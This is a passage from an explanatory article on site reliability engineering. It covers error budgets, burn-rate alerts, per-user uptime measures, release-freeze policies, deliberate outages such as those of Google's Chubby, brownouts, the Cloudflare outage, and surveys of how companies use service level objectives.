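Total downtime doesn't show how failures are spread over time. Hauer and colleagues compare ten seconds of trouble at the start of every hour with one six-hour outage each quarter at a busy time. Both add up to six hours of downtime in 90 days. The ten-second failures are a minor nuisance, since people can try again and get through, but the long outage lasts most of a working day.

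In a service with little traffic, a single failed request can trigger an alert. If the service receives 10 requests an hour and one fails, the hourly error rate is 10 percent. At an objective of 99.9 percent, this is a burn rate of 100 (Google's chapter has 1,000, apparently by mistake), which is high enough for the system to page an engineer. That one failure has used 13.9 percent of the 30-day budget, which allows only seven failures.

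Busy services can have the same trouble at night. The threshold of 14.4 corresponds to 2 percent of the budget only if the hour has average traffic. At four in the morning the game receives 300 requests an hour, so five failures are enough to wake someone, although they use only 0.5 percent of the budget. At eight in the evening the same error rate produces about 65 failures, which use 6.5 percent of the budget.

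Google suggests adding artificial requests, monitoring several small services together, having the app retry automatically, or accepting a lower objective. Artificial requests can hide real failures by succeeding while real requests fail, which keeps the average high. Monitoring services together can also hide failures, because a small service can fail completely without much effect on the combined figure.

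The most serious errors are probably those that the team has put in the wrong category, because the budget calculation won't reveal them. The game's team counts only server faults as failures, which in Thurgood's *Example SLO Document* (2018) means status codes from 500 to 599. If a new version of the game wrongly rejected every player's password and returned code 401, for a failed login, measured availability would be 100 percent even though nobody could play.

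Mogul, Isaacs and Welch (2017), in *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures*, report a real case at Google with a similar structure. A router falsely reported that a lightly used link was full. Other programs passed the figure on, and the program that manages bandwidth tried to slow traffic until the link had room again, but the router kept reporting that it was full. Some servers were at risk of losing their connection even though every service involved was fully "available".

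Exclusions can produce the same effect. If the game's team decided that requests during the supplier's outage were not valid events, its month would have 600 failures instead of 1,100 and it would comfortably meet its objective, even though the players' experience would be the same. Teams can check for this by comparing the budget with complaints. In an example from Google, users filed 40 support tickets on a day when the service lost no budget, which suggests that the team wasn't counting something its users cared about.

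### Measuring uptime for each user

Hauer and his colleagues at Google proposed a measure called windowed user-uptime to deal with several of these problems. It treats each person's own requests as tests of whether the service is working. After a successful request, the service counts as up for that person until the next request, and after a failed one it counts as down. If the gap between two requests is unusually long (more than 30 minutes for Gmail), the person was probably doing something else, and the gap doesn't count. The results for all users then go into one fraction:

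user-uptime = total uptime of all users / (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

Mukherji (2021), describing Pinterest's version of user-uptime, gives the example of a user who makes three requests, two of which succeed, for a success rate of 66.7 percent. But the service was up for only one of the four units of time, so user-uptime is 25 percent. The two measures can differ this way when someone gets an error and waits a while before trying again.

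Hauer and colleagues first tried the measure on simulated users. In an hour with a 15-minute total outage, user-uptime and the share of successful requests were both around 75 percent, but user-uptime varied less between runs. When the simulated users retried their failed requests, the share of successful requests fell below 75 percent, while user-uptime stayed close to it.

Data from Google's office software showed that this bias matters in practice. In one large group of users, the most active 1 percent produced 62 percent of all events, so the success rate mostly described their experience. In another case, Gmail appeared to be doing badly for a customer with more than 100,000 users because an outside program that a few of them had connected to their mailboxes kept repeating a failed request. The repeated failures affected user-uptime much less.

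The "windowed" part addresses the problem of averages. For every window length from one minute to a month, the software finds the window with the worst availability. The worst hour of a month is at least as bad as its worst day, because a day's availability is an average over its hours and at least one hour must be no better than that average. Plotting these worst values against window length gives a curve, and a sharp bend in it shows how long the worst incident lasted.

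The main finding came from comparing Google Drive with Hangouts, Google's chat service. Both had a monthly availability of 99.972 percent (the published figures are scaled because Google keeps the real ones secret). The curve for Hangouts had a bend at four hours, so a single episode had caused most of its downtime. Drive's curve had no such bend, because Drive was failing briefly all the time and would keep doing so every month until engineers found the cause. Under an error budget based on the monthly figure, the two services would have looked equally reliable.

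The evidence comes from the people who designed the measure, who compared it with simulations and engineers' diagnoses, not with users' own accounts of how well the service worked. The formula gives more weight to someone who plays the game for six hours a day than to someone who plays for ten minutes, so it doesn't quite weigh every user equally, although its designers describe it that way. Sending requests faster no longer gives a user more weight.

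User-uptime also needs detailed logs that link each request to a user, and someone still has to define a failed request. Google took about a year to introduce it across its office applications, and spent most of that time deciding which operations to count and whether a user could notice when one failed.

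## What a team must do when the budget is spent

Measuring an error budget changes nothing unless people have agreed to act on it. Google calls a target below 100 percent "an SLO without teeth" if nobody knows how to use it. An error budget policy solves this with a written agreement on what the team must do when the budget runs low or runs out.

### The release control loop

Under the basic feedback loop, a team continues releases until the budget is gone, then stops them and puts more work into testing and reliability. The monitoring system can provide a neutral measure of the budget because neither the developers nor the SREs can change its figure by arguing.

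Google calls this on/off technique "bang/bang" control, a term from control engineering for a controller with only two settings. An example is a simple thermostat, which runs the heater at full power below the chosen temperature and turns it off above that temperature. The drawback is that a team doesn't have to slow down as its budget runs low. The multiplayer game's developers may release at full speed with one permitted failure left, then must stop releasing after one more failure.

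Google considers it more effective to slow releases down, or undo recent ones, when the budget is nearly gone than to freeze them completely. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) treats a complete freeze as a last resort. A team that normally spends 95 percent of its time on features and 5 percent on reliability could agree to split its time evenly while it is below its objective. It could also pay for extra copies of the service, if more capacity would prevent the failures, or appoint one person to study the failures and recommend fixes. That last option works only if the company has promised in advance to prioritize the recommendations.

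Even the on/off version can make developers careful before they reach the limit. Suppose the game has 200 permitted failures left and its developers would like to skip some tests. A bad release that made 300 requests fail would block everything else they planned to launch that month, so they have a reason to test more without the SREs persuading them. But this works only if the developers believe someone will stop their launches.

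Alex Bramley, who helped write one of Google's policies, said on the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering that a policy needs an executive sponsor, because the first people it inconveniences will ask whether it applies to them. The sponsor only has to point to the policy, and after a while people stop asking. He thinks a policy that no executive will sign is probably not worth writing.

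Google also wants product managers, developers and SREs to approve the policy before anyone needs it. Product managers must agree that performance below the objective is bad enough to justify engineers' time. Developers must agree to reduce the risk to users once the budget runs out, and SREs must agree that they can defend the objective without wearing themselves out. If one group refuses, the objective may be wrong. Google also advises teams to go back and approve the policy again if people disagree about applying it after the budget has run out. That is riskier, because anyone who dislikes a freeze can then reopen the agreement meant to settle the matter.

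### The workbook's example policy

Thurgood's policy for the fictional game requires the team to halt all changes and releases, including changes to data, if the game has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks. The halt lasts until the game is back within its objective. The chief technology officer settles any disagreement about the calculation or about what the team must do.

Thurgood's policy exempts security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, those for which engineers drop everything else. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, an appendix to the 2016 book, exempts bug fixes only if they address a cause of the increased errors. Under Thurgood's policy, a team could also release an urgent fix for an unrelated problem.

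The freeze applies whatever caused the failures, but the cause determines what the developers work on during it. They must work on reliability if a bug in their code or a mistake in their procedures pushed the game over its budget, or if the review of an outage finds a way to make the game less dependent on another service. They may keep writing features, but not release them, if the cause was a company-wide network problem or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases. They may also do so if the failures affected only users outside the objective, such as testers who deliberately overloaded the game.

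Any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the four-week budget requires a postmortem, a written review of what happened and why. The review must produce at least one top-priority task that addresses the underlying cause. If one type of outage uses more than 20 percent of a quarter's budget, the team must put a top-priority item in its plan for the next quarter.

In the game's bad month from the previous section, the faulty release used 30 percent of the budget and the login supplier's outage used 50 percent, so these rules require a postmortem for both. The freeze begins with the outage on day 24 and lasts until day 31, when the faulty release no longer counts against the budget.

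It is less clear whether the developers have to work on reliability during that week. Their own mistakes, the release and a small bug, caused only 600 failures, which fit within the budget, and the supplier is an outside company, not a team that can freeze its releases. If the postmortem found that players who had already logged in could have kept playing without the supplier, the developers would have to make that possible. Otherwise the policy lets the team decide, or the chief technology officer if the team's members disagree.

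Thurgood writes that the policy is not a punishment but gives teams permission to concentrate on reliability when the data show that reliability matters more than features. Developers whose launch is delayed by a supplier's outage may still feel punished. Google answers that everyone shares responsibility for uptime, and knowing who caused the outages does not help the players affected by them.

### Escalating in steps

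A policy can also take effect before the budget runs out and become stricter as the problem continues. Google Cloud's *エラー バジェットの使い過ぎが意味するもの* (2018), from the Japanese edition of a series by Google's engineers, describes such a policy with four thresholds. Bramley has said this policy is a lightly edited version of the one for the Google Play app store.

| Threshold | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
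| 1 | An alert shows that the objective is at risk | SREs investigate and limit the harm. Developers hear about it but need not act |
| 2 | SREs conclude that they need help | The SREs and developers on call give priority to finding and fixing the cause |
| 3 | Threshold 2 has applied for a week without a solution, and the 30-day budget is gone | SREs stop feature releases and ask for developers to drop non-urgent work |
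| 4 | Threshold 3 has applied for a week without a solution, and either the 90-day budget is gone or the developers refuse to stop feature work | SREs ask executives for more engineers, or stop supporting the service |

Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, test the policy on hypothetical cases. In one, a service with an objective of 99.9 percent normally fails 0.05 percent of requests, half its allowance, until a faulty change raises the error rate to 0.15 percent. Nobody is paged, because the burn rate is only 1.5 and the team's alert fires only when a single hour uses nine hours' worth of budget.

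On day 5 the errors have used a week's budget, and the monitoring system sends the SREs a ticket. They bring in the developers on day 7. Because the processors are working harder than before, both teams suspect that the program has become slow. Some simple improvements reach users on day 16 but don't reduce the errors. By then, two weeks of daily releases have made it impractical to go back to the old version.

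The 30-day budget runs out on day 20. The SREs stop releases, and two developers and one SRE make the fault their first priority. They make the service noticeably more efficient, but the errors continue. On day 60 the 90-day budget runs out too, and the SREs ask executives for much more of the developers' time. The developers then find problems in the design and rewrite some features, and the error rate returns to normal. The blocked features then go out in batches.

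The dates follow from the error rate:

days until the budget runs out = length of the period × 0.1 / 0.15

This gives 20 days for the 30-day budget and 60 days for the 90-day budget, but it assumes that both budgets were full when the fault appeared. A rolling window would also contain the ordinary errors from the weeks before. If *x* is the number of days since the fault appeared, the 30-day budget runs out when

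0.15*x* + 0.05 × (30 − *x*) = 0.1 × 30

so *x* is 15. The same calculation gives 45 days for the 90-day budget. A team that applied the policy to a true rolling window would therefore freeze releases five days earlier than in the article.

The freeze got people to work on the fault, which was already in the running service and so couldn't be removed by stopping releases. Bramley explains that developers see little point in finishing features that can't go out, so their managers will usually lend a couple of engineers to unblock everyone else. He thinks faults like this one, which use up the budget slowly, test a team's commitment most, because fixing a slightly raised error rate is easy to put off, while nobody argues for their new feature right after a four-hour outage.

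Tipton and Bramley treat a short, severe outage very differently from Thurgood. A supplier team's bad release makes half of all requests fail for an hour, which uses about 70 percent of the 30-day budget. With ordinary errors added, the service exceeds its budget. Thurgood's policy would halt releases. The Google Play policy lets them continue if the cause is known and the SREs judge that this kind of fault is rare or that they have dealt with it well enough.

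The policy avoids the freeze by defining "back within the objective" by the causes of failures instead of their total. Engineers must have found the cause and fixed the whole class of problem, or have automated the repair. If the problem is very unlikely to threaten the objective again, they can wait a week instead. Undoing one bad change by hand is not enough. This makes sense if the purpose of a freeze is to get faults fixed, but it makes the budget less neutral, because the SREs must judge whether an outage is likely to happen again. Google Cloud accepts this for a competitive market where speed matters a great deal, but warns that the policy would probably be a poor fit for a service with a target of 99.99 percent or higher.

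### Ending a freeze early

If one outage uses a whole month's budget in a day, a strict policy with a rolling window freezes releases for a month. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not accept this. They also suggest waiting to resume releases until a fifth of the budget is available again, so that the next small fault doesn't cause another freeze. Strictly applied, this would make the freeze last longer than a month.

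Long freezes also create risks. If developers keep writing features they can't release, the changes pile up and reach users all at once. Google regularly sees this after it halts changes for Black Friday or New Year, and expects unusually many failures in the following week. Hilton and colleagues therefore stress that developers should spend a freeze on reliability. Thurgood lets teams continue feature work after someone else's outage, which carries the same risk.

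Google Cloud's policy lets SREs lift a freeze early once they have found and fixed the cause, in effect using some of the future budget in advance. On day 24 the game is 100 failures over its limit, but 300 old failures will drop out of the count a week later. If its engineers trust the repair, they can resume releases now and expect to be within the objective by then. Lifting the freeze early is riskier when ordinary errors already use most of the budget, because another fault could keep the service below its objective for much longer.

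Sometimes a company has to launch a feature on a fixed date, such as the day of a conference. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving product managers a "silver bullet", a very limited right to override a freeze. Using it counts as a failure and requires a postmortem, to discourage them from treating every launch as an emergency.

### Changing the objective

A team can also end a freeze by lowering its objective, which is legitimate when there is evidence that users don't mind the lower level of service. In its table of recommended responses, Google advises a team that misses its objective to loosen it if customers are satisfied. If they are dissatisfied, Google advises making alerts more sensitive, or fixing the product if the service also takes a lot of manual work.

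Hilton and colleagues give the example of a service that is allowed 43 minutes of downtime a month but regularly has 50 to 60. Its owners should check whether the bad periods affected sales, complaints and the time people spend on the site. If overspending the budget by half costs 1 percent of revenue, they might reasonably lower the objective to 99.5 percent instead of paying for more reliability. But the evidence covers only about 65 minutes of downtime a month, so it would support an objective of 99.85 percent much better than 99.5 percent, which permits 216 minutes.

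They also warn against enlarging the budget by half every period because "users don't really care". Four such increases would raise a 0.1 percent budget to about 0.5 percent, though no single increase looked large. To prevent this, the team should record the data and reasoning behind each objective, so anyone who wants to change it has to explain what has changed since it was set.

Developers may also want to loosen the objective for a while to launch an important feature. Google Cloud allows this, but SREs may insist that the developers go on call and handle the extra failures themselves until they are ready to restore the old target.

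A team may find that users need a stricter objective than the service can meet. Enforcing that objective immediately would freeze releases permanently. Google suggests tracking it as an "aspirational" objective while engineers improve the service, and explicitly exempting it from consequences in the error budget policy.

### Reclassifying errors and granting exceptions

A team can restore its budget without repairing anything by changing which failures count. This is legitimate when the monitoring system has recorded errors that no user experienced, and Thurgood's policy lets the team continue feature work in that case. The policy also requires the team to work on reliability if the system missed real failures that would have put the game over its budget. If a team's changes to the count are always in its own favour, they are probably not real corrections.

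GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, the policy of a company that hosts software projects, removes some of the temptation. Each group of developers is responsible for the errors in its own features. A group can transfer a feature to another group, but past errors stay with the original group, so a transfer can't clear an overspent budget. When an outage in a shared system, such as the database, has a large effect on a group's figures, the group can ask for a manual adjustment. The discussion is open and forms part of a monthly report.

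When a GitLab group exceeds its error budget of 20 minutes in 28 days, reliability takes priority over features, but GitLab doesn't freeze releases. A group that exceeds its budget three months in a row may face further restrictions. A group can ask for a temporary exception if it has planned and funded the repairs but needs more than a month to finish them, or if a major business goal has to come first and won't directly affect the site's reliability. A senior product manager has to confirm the business need, and a senior infrastructure manager has to confirm that the exception won't harm the site. One group received a looser target of 99.79 percent, or about 85 minutes, while it worked on the site's long-term capacity. That exception was due for review in April 2026, or earlier if the group's features came to account for more than 5 percent of traffic.

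GitLab also accepts requests from groups that have planned the repairs but are still looking for funding. This is harder to justify, because the group can keep exceeding its error budget until someone pays for the work. At the review date, managers must at least decide again whether to let that continue.

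## Planned downtime and the target as an upper limit

Error budget policies deal with services that fail too often. Google has also had trouble with a service that failed so rarely that other teams stopped planning for its outages.

### Chubby

The service is Chubby, a "lock service" that Google's own programs use to coordinate. A program that runs on thousands of machines often needs exactly one of them to act as leader. The candidates all request the same lock from Chubby, and only one can hold it at a time. The machine that gets the lock becomes the leader and writes its address in a small file where the others can look it up.

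In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Burrows (2006) explains that each Chubby installation, or cell, usually has five servers with copies of the same data and keeps working as long as at least three of them are up. Most cells serve a single data centre. A global cell has its servers in distant regions, so it is almost always up.

Google's developers first used Chubby to choose leaders, but soon also used it to distribute configuration files and help programs find one another, according to Virji and Suriar's *Looking at SRE Needs and Trends over Two Decades with a Single Service* (2023). By 2006 most of the company's systems used it as a directory. Burrows found that developers rarely thought about how likely Chubby was to fail. One team's system of hundreds of machines began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new master server,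 although the switch typically took seconds.

Chubby's ordinary failures did little to correct this. Burrows counted 61 outages in a sample of cells over a combined 700 days of operation, excluding those caused by maintenance that shut down a whole data centre. Of these, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most applications much. The other nine amount to about one per cell every 11 weeks. The global cell failed so rarely that teams built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

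In 2006 Google's Chubby engineers reviewed other teams' plans, supplied software that shielded applications from short outages, and used the review after each outage to make those applications less sensitive to the next one. These measures were evidently not enough, because Google later adopted planned outages. If real failures have not brought global Chubby below its target in a quarter, SREs take it down on purpose. Teams that have come to depend on it then find out soon after writing the code rather than years later in a real emergency.

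In SE Radio's *Episode 548 Alex Hidalgo on Implementing Service Level Objectives* (2023), Hidalgo, a former Google engineer, recalls emails warning that Chubby would be turned off on Thursday at three o'clock for the five minutes left in the quarter's budget. Something broke every time, even though the documentation already told engineers to rely only on their local cell. This is one engineer's recollection, but it suggests that neither documentation nor advance warning was enough to remove the dependencies.

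A five-minute outage would still miss some dependencies on Chubby. A program that reads its settings from Chubby only when it starts will pass the test unless it restarts during those five minutes.

The Chubby rule goes further than a satiable target. With a budget of 1,000 failures, 400 and 900 are equally good under a satiable target, but a team that follows the Chubby rule prefers 900 if it can choose when the extra failures happen.

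### "Don't overachieve"

Google generalises from Chubby in advice headed "Don't overachieve". Users build on the service they actually get rather than on the published objective, especially when the users are other programs. Hidalgo adds that a run of nearly perfect quarters rarely lasts. If a service with a 99 percent target stays close to 100 percent for most of a year and then returns to its usual level, its users will feel let down even though it is still meeting its target.

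The advice partly conflicts with another tactic in the same chapter, keeping the internal objective stricter than the published one. A team that always meets the stricter objective will always exceed the published one, so users will come to expect the better service. Google suggests that teams may use both tactics, but then the stricter objective has to be the upper limit.

Switching a service off is the most drastic way to lower expectations. A team can also throttle it by slowing down or refusing some requests, or design it so that it runs no faster when few people are using it. Suppose the multiplayer game has 600 permitted failures to spare and its team refuses 0.06 percent of requests throughout the four weeks. An app that automatically retries would nearly always succeed the second time, so players would hardly suffer, but nobody would discover a hidden dependency either. Similarly,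 when Burrows's team deliberately delayed requests from programs that were overusing Chubby, developers noticed only when the delays exceeded ten seconds and happened repeatedly.

Brownouts, which are brief, scheduled failures, are harder to overlook. GitHub (2026) scheduled them for 16 and 23 July 2026, before permanently closing its GitHub Models service on 30 July. GitHub (2026) also planned a brownout for 14 July, temporarily turning off SHA-1, an old cryptographic method it was about to remove. Such brownouts prepare users for a permanent change, whereas Google meant to keep Chubby running. But they work in much the same way, because the owner of a forgotten script may ignore an announcement and still notice when the script stops working.

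### Three ways to count planned downtime

Whether a planned interruption lowers a service's score depends on how the team counts it. Some teams leave scheduled maintenance out of the calculation. Google did this some years ago for its Ads Frontend, the website where advertisers and publishers set up and monitor their campaigns. Most of these users worked during business hours, so Google accepted regular maintenance outages and counted them as planned downtime, which its availability targets exclude.

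Commercial tools now offer the same option. New Relic's monitoring product counts planned maintenance against the objective by default, but customers can exclude it (*Service level maintenance windows*). New Relic made the feature generally available in May 2026, and its *SLM update* (2026) describes counting maintenance as "unfairly depleting" the budget. Excluding maintenance is reasonable if hardly anyone wants to use the service at the time, as with the Ads Frontend, but less so for a game with players awake at every hour.

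Exclusion is also easy to abuse, because a team could relabel a bad outage as maintenance. Grafana Labs' *Maintenance windows for Grafana SLO*, which covers a rival product, describes two safeguards against this. By default only administrators can create a maintenance window, and no window can start in the past. Grafana SLO also stops sending burn rate alerts for the affected objectives during a window. If something unrelated breaks then, the failures don't count against the budget, and engineers need another alert to find out about them.

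The alternative is to count maintenance downtime against the error budget. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* allows a team to spend its budget on anything, as long as it does not overspend. Maintenance then leaves less of the budget for releases. Hidalgo recalls a company where several people had spent three months planning a failover, which moves a service from one set of machines to another. A week before the failover, he pointed out that a recent incident had used up the budget, and they agreed that they couldn't take the risk.

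Putting off maintenance can be risky too. In GitLab's *Process for planned downtime windows*, an engineer reports that 10 minutes of planned downtime would have helped avoid a four-hour outage, and asks whether the company has a downtime budget for maintenance. A target of 99.9 percent allows 40 minutes of downtime in four weeks, so 10 minutes is a quarter of the budget and four hours is six times the budget.

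The remaining kind of planned interruption is an outage meant to use up surplus budget, as Google did with Chubby. To compare all three, suppose the game receives its usual million requests in four weeks, about 25 a minute, and 400 of them fail for ordinary reasons. Maintenance takes 20 minutes and blocks about 500 requests. An outage to use up the whole surplus of 600 failures would last about 24 minutes.

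| What the team does | Failures players meet | Failures counted | Measured availability | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planned interruption | 400 | 400 | 99.96% | 600 |
| Maintenance, excluded from the count | 900 | 400 | 99.96% | 600 |
| Maintenance, paid for from the budget | 900 | 900 | 99.91% | 100 |
| Outage to use up the surplus | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.90% | 0 |

The players have the same experience in both months with maintenance. But if the team excludes the maintenance, its developers still have 600 failures to use on releases. If they use all 600, players will experience 1,500 failures and availability will be 99.85 percent, but the team will report 99.9 percent.

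The method of counting also affects what the team does in a worse month. Suppose 700 requests have already failed for ordinary reasons. A team that excludes maintenance from its error budget can go ahead with the work. A team that counts maintenance against the budget would end up with 1,200 failures and a release freeze, so it has a reason to wait or find a way to avoid downtime. A team that wants to use up its surplus would need only a 12-minute outage, or none if ordinary failures had already used the whole budget. The same choice arises for any deliberate interruption, including a drill in which people switch off an AI system.

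### Power cuts and Cloudflare

The argument for deliberate outages also applies outside computing. In October 2019 the Californian power company PG&E deliberately cut power to many of its customers. Some of them needed electricity to breathe safely while asleep, keep their insulin cold or run a medicine delivery device that needed power every four hours. Jeff Kaufman (2019), in *Planned Power Outages*, agrees that the blackout was dangerous for them, but considers it just as much of a problem that they needed perfectly reliable power from a grid not built to provide it.

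Kaufman describes an "awkward valley" between two safer extremes. People keep some kind of backup if the power fails every few years, and they don't need one if it never fails. In between, the power is reliable enough that people forget it can fail, but not reliable enough for them to stake their lives on it. California can't solve this by spending more on its grid, because an earthquake could still cut the power. So he proposes that insurers cover backup power for medical equipment, that patients receive it by default, and that the power company hold a test outage whenever about a year has passed without a real one.

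Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites to visitors and filters out attacks on them, had an unplanned outage on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection software. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software crashed. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic. The outage affected ChatGPT, Canva and Grindr, among others, according to TechInformed's *Cloudflare outage exposes fragility of internet*.

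Many customers could not switch to another provider because they first had to log in to Cloudflare's control panel. The login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Other customers bypassed Cloudflare and then faced attacks it had been blocking. A security specialist told Krebs on Security (2025) that some companies' developers might have been careless about common attacks because Cloudflare blocked those attacks. Another called the outage "a free tabletop exercise", meaning a rehearsal for responding to an emergency.

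Some companies did not know that they depended on Cloudflare. In *brownouts reveal system boundaries*, jyn, a former Cloudflare employee, describes finding out that a time-tracking tool relied on Cloudflare only after the tool stopped working. The post proposes that every internet provider should be required to go down for at least 24 hours a year, so that everyone else has to keep a backup plan. Twenty-four hours is nearly three times the yearly downtime that a 99.9 percent target permits.

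Finding a dependency does not remove it, though. Cloudflare had another outage less than three weeks later. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledges that its security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for repairs in both outages. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services. It tested its emergency procedures with more than 200 people in April 2026, according to its later *Code Orange* post. Such an exercise can reveal some of the same weaknesses without taking any websites offline, but only among the systems and people the organisers think to include.

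### Objections

Deliberate outages do certain harm to users now to prevent uncertain harm later, and neither Google nor Hidalgo gives figures that would show whether this is worthwhile. They make most sense when users can reduce their dependence on the service. Google's developers could rewrite a program that relied too heavily on Chubby. The game's players can't do much to prepare for 24 minutes without the game, so an outage would annoy them and teach them nothing. The game's team would do better to use its surplus on releases.

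Few teams are likely to have the authority to plan downtime, either. The people whose programs broke when Chubby went down worked for the same company as the people who switched it off. A company that deliberately takes down a service for paying customers may owe them refunds under its contracts. jyn notes that Google does not brown out its external services because it would lose customers. A rule that applied to every provider would remove that competitive disadvantage, but a government would have to impose it.

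The hardest cases are people who depend on a service and cannot prepare in time. Kaufman's proposal would provide backup power as well as the test outages, and it would be reckless to hold the tests before the equipment arrived. Preparation is sometimes quick. A hospital, for example, can keep printed patient records next to the beds in case its network fails. Where preparation takes longer, the provider can let people opt out for a while. CircleCI's *Managing resource class brownouts* describes how customers of a software-testing service can turn off its brownouts while they move to newer machines. The old machines still disappear on the announced date, so customers who turn off these warnings and don't move will lose the service.

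### How common the practice is

The nearest survey evidence is in *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) by Catchpoint, a company that sells monitoring tools, which collected 418 responses in July and August 2025. The survey asked how much tolerance respondents' organisations had for planned failures in live systems. Thirteen percent answered high, 42 percent moderate, and 45 percent low or very low. Only 17 percent said their organisations regularly ran experiments with such failures, and 34 percent said theirs never had.

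The question concerned chaos experiments, in which engineers break part of a system to see how well the rest keeps working, rather than outages meant to use up surplus budget. Google notes that such experiments serve a different purpose from Chubby's outages, although they can also help to set expectations. A company might willingly disconnect one server to see whether the others take over, but refuse to switch off a healthy service merely for exceeding its uptime target. The 13 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many companies do what Google did with Chubby, and the true share is probably much smaller. Hidalgo, who has spent years helping companies adopt objectives, says that "very few people get to this".

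## How teams keep their error budgets in practice

Google's most demanding recommendation is to switch off a healthy service to use up its error budget. Its everyday rules are less demanding. Teams should keep the objective below 100 percent, review it from time to time, and put reliability ahead of features when the budget is gone. Many companies now have objectives of some kind, but there is much less evidence that they act when a budget is spent. The companies that have described their practice in detail seldom mention stopping releases.

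### Google's survey of 2020

*SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports on a survey of 572 professionals for Google and the publisher O'Reilly. A third were developers and only 7 percent were SREs. Their answers are old now, but nobody seems to have asked the same questions in as much detail since.

Forty-six percent used service level objectives, and two-thirds of those had started within the previous three years. About half of those without objectives planned to adopt them. Most adopters had objectives for only some of their services, and 12 percent had them for all.

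Another 12 percent of users, perhaps 30 people, set their strictest objective at 100 percent, which leaves no error budget. A budget of zero can make sense for losses such as privacy breaches, but 87 percent of users were measuring availability, where Google considers 100 percent the wrong target. Nearly 30 percent of users set their strictest objective at 90 percent or lower. An objective of 90 percent permits three days of downtime a month.

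It is hard to tell how often these teams overspent. Eighty percent of users said they met their objectives often or almost always, 35 percent said sometimes, and 1 percent said never. These figures total more than 100 percent, so the groups must overlap.

Fifty-four percent of users did not review their objectives regularly. Only 12 percent reviewed them after exceeding an error budget, while a quarter did so when management demanded it. Still, 90 percent took some action when a service missed its objective. Most often this was an internal step without disciplinary consequences, which could include a meeting or a release freeze. Nearly a third offered service credits to all users, including those the outage had not affected.

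### 24 percent or 89 percent

Two more recent surveys seem to contradict each other. In 2025, Catchpoint asked its 418 respondents which practices their teams actively used to detect or mitigate slow performance. Dashboards and alerts came first, at 67 percent. Objectives and error budgets came fifth in the chart, at 24 percent. Dynatrace (2026), which also sells monitoring software, reports that 89 percent of SREs use objectives "across at least some teams or systems".

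| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Share using objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and Forsgren, 2020 | Professionals in many roles | How long they had used objectives | 46% |
| McCoy and Forsgren, 2020 | The same people | Which practices they used in their own work | 34% |
| Catchpoint, 2025 | Reliability staff of all ranks | What their team actively used against slow performance | 24% |
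| Dynatrace, 2025–26 | Leaders and managers at large companies | Whether at least some teams or systems had objectives | 89% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Suppose a company has ten teams. Three have objectives, and one of those three uses them to notice slow pages. The company's head of operations would truthfully tell Dynatrace that it uses objectives. If one person from each team answered Catchpoint's question, only one in ten would choose objectives. The two answers from 2020 show that wording matters even when the respondents are the same. McCoy and Forsgren suspect that the word "we" in the first question led people to answer for their whole organisation.

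The samples differ too. Dynatrace surveyed 919 people at companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year. In 2020, 64 percent of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees had an SRE team, compared with 32 percent at companies with 100 employees or fewer. Senior people may also see more progress than their staff. When Catchpoint asked whether AI had reduced repetitive work, 60 percent of directors said yes, compared with 38 percent of people who managed nobody.

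Large companies that have objectives do not always use them throughout the business. Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering* (2026) puts broad use across the organisation at "more than half". Its respondents mostly used objectives to support commitments to customers, set reliability goals and check service quality. Nearly half said too many data sources and metrics made objectives hard to define and manage.

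All three surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject, and their respondents probably cared more about reliability than the average engineer. None of the surveys shows how many teams stop releasing when their error budget runs out.

### Hidalgo's second thoughts

Alex Hidalgo, the former Google engineer who recalled Chubby's planned outages, now thinks Google put too much emphasis on the rule that teams ship features while budget remains and otherwise work on reliability. In *The One With SLOs*, an episode of Google's podcast, he says that spending so much time on this rule was one of the "biggest mistakes" in the company's first two books. He thinks the rule worked very well for most teams at Google, but that too many other companies took it to be the whole method.

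He objects that the rule treats reliability as separate from features, when it is itself a feature, and that it assumes the people who watch the budget control the code. Brian Singer, who co-founded the software company Nobl9, where Hidalgo also works, has seen banks where a single login passes through 50 or 60 systems. The team responsible for that login can't freeze releases in all of them. The multiplayer game's team had the same problem on a smaller scale when its outside login supplier went down.

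According to Singer, some companies conclude that they can't apply the rule and so set no objectives. He and Hidalgo recommend a looser approach. The team that writes and runs a service should choose its objective, with a central group advising. When a user task depends on several teams' systems, a product manager, director or vice president should own the objective and make the decisions that follow from it.

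Hidalgo's most successful teams reviewed their budgets in a weekly meeting. If a service was using its budget for no obvious reason, they asked someone to investigate over the following week. Singer describes a customer whose programs used a little budget every time they restarted. Nobody investigated until more frequent restarts began using more of the budget, and then engineers found an underlying fault. He also recommends setting a date every quarter, or once or twice a year, to check that each objective still measures the right thing.

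The approach requires less of a company, but it gives up much of what made the error budget useful in disputes. Google introduced the budget so that developers and SREs wouldn't have to negotiate over every launch. If a spent budget only starts a discussion, the developers may win it. Hidalgo and Singer give no figures comparing the two approaches, and Nobl9 sells software for managing objectives, so it gains if more companies use them. They do admit to failures, including one of Nobl9's earliest customers, which left because its leaders had introduced objectives without persuading the engineers that they were useful.

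### Evernote and Schlumberger

McCoy and Forsgren include detailed accounts of two companies that adopted objectives with Google's help. Neither account includes an actual freeze. In both, the most important effect of the numbers was that managers agreed to pay for repairs.

Evernote, a note-taking service with 225 million users, began setting objectives in April 2017. Its main target was 99.95 percent availability. Nearly everything users did relied on one database, the Userstore, which had a major outage about every six months. During one series of incidents it stopped responding properly every morning, and restarting it helped only for a while. One outage used 600 percent of the 30-day budget:

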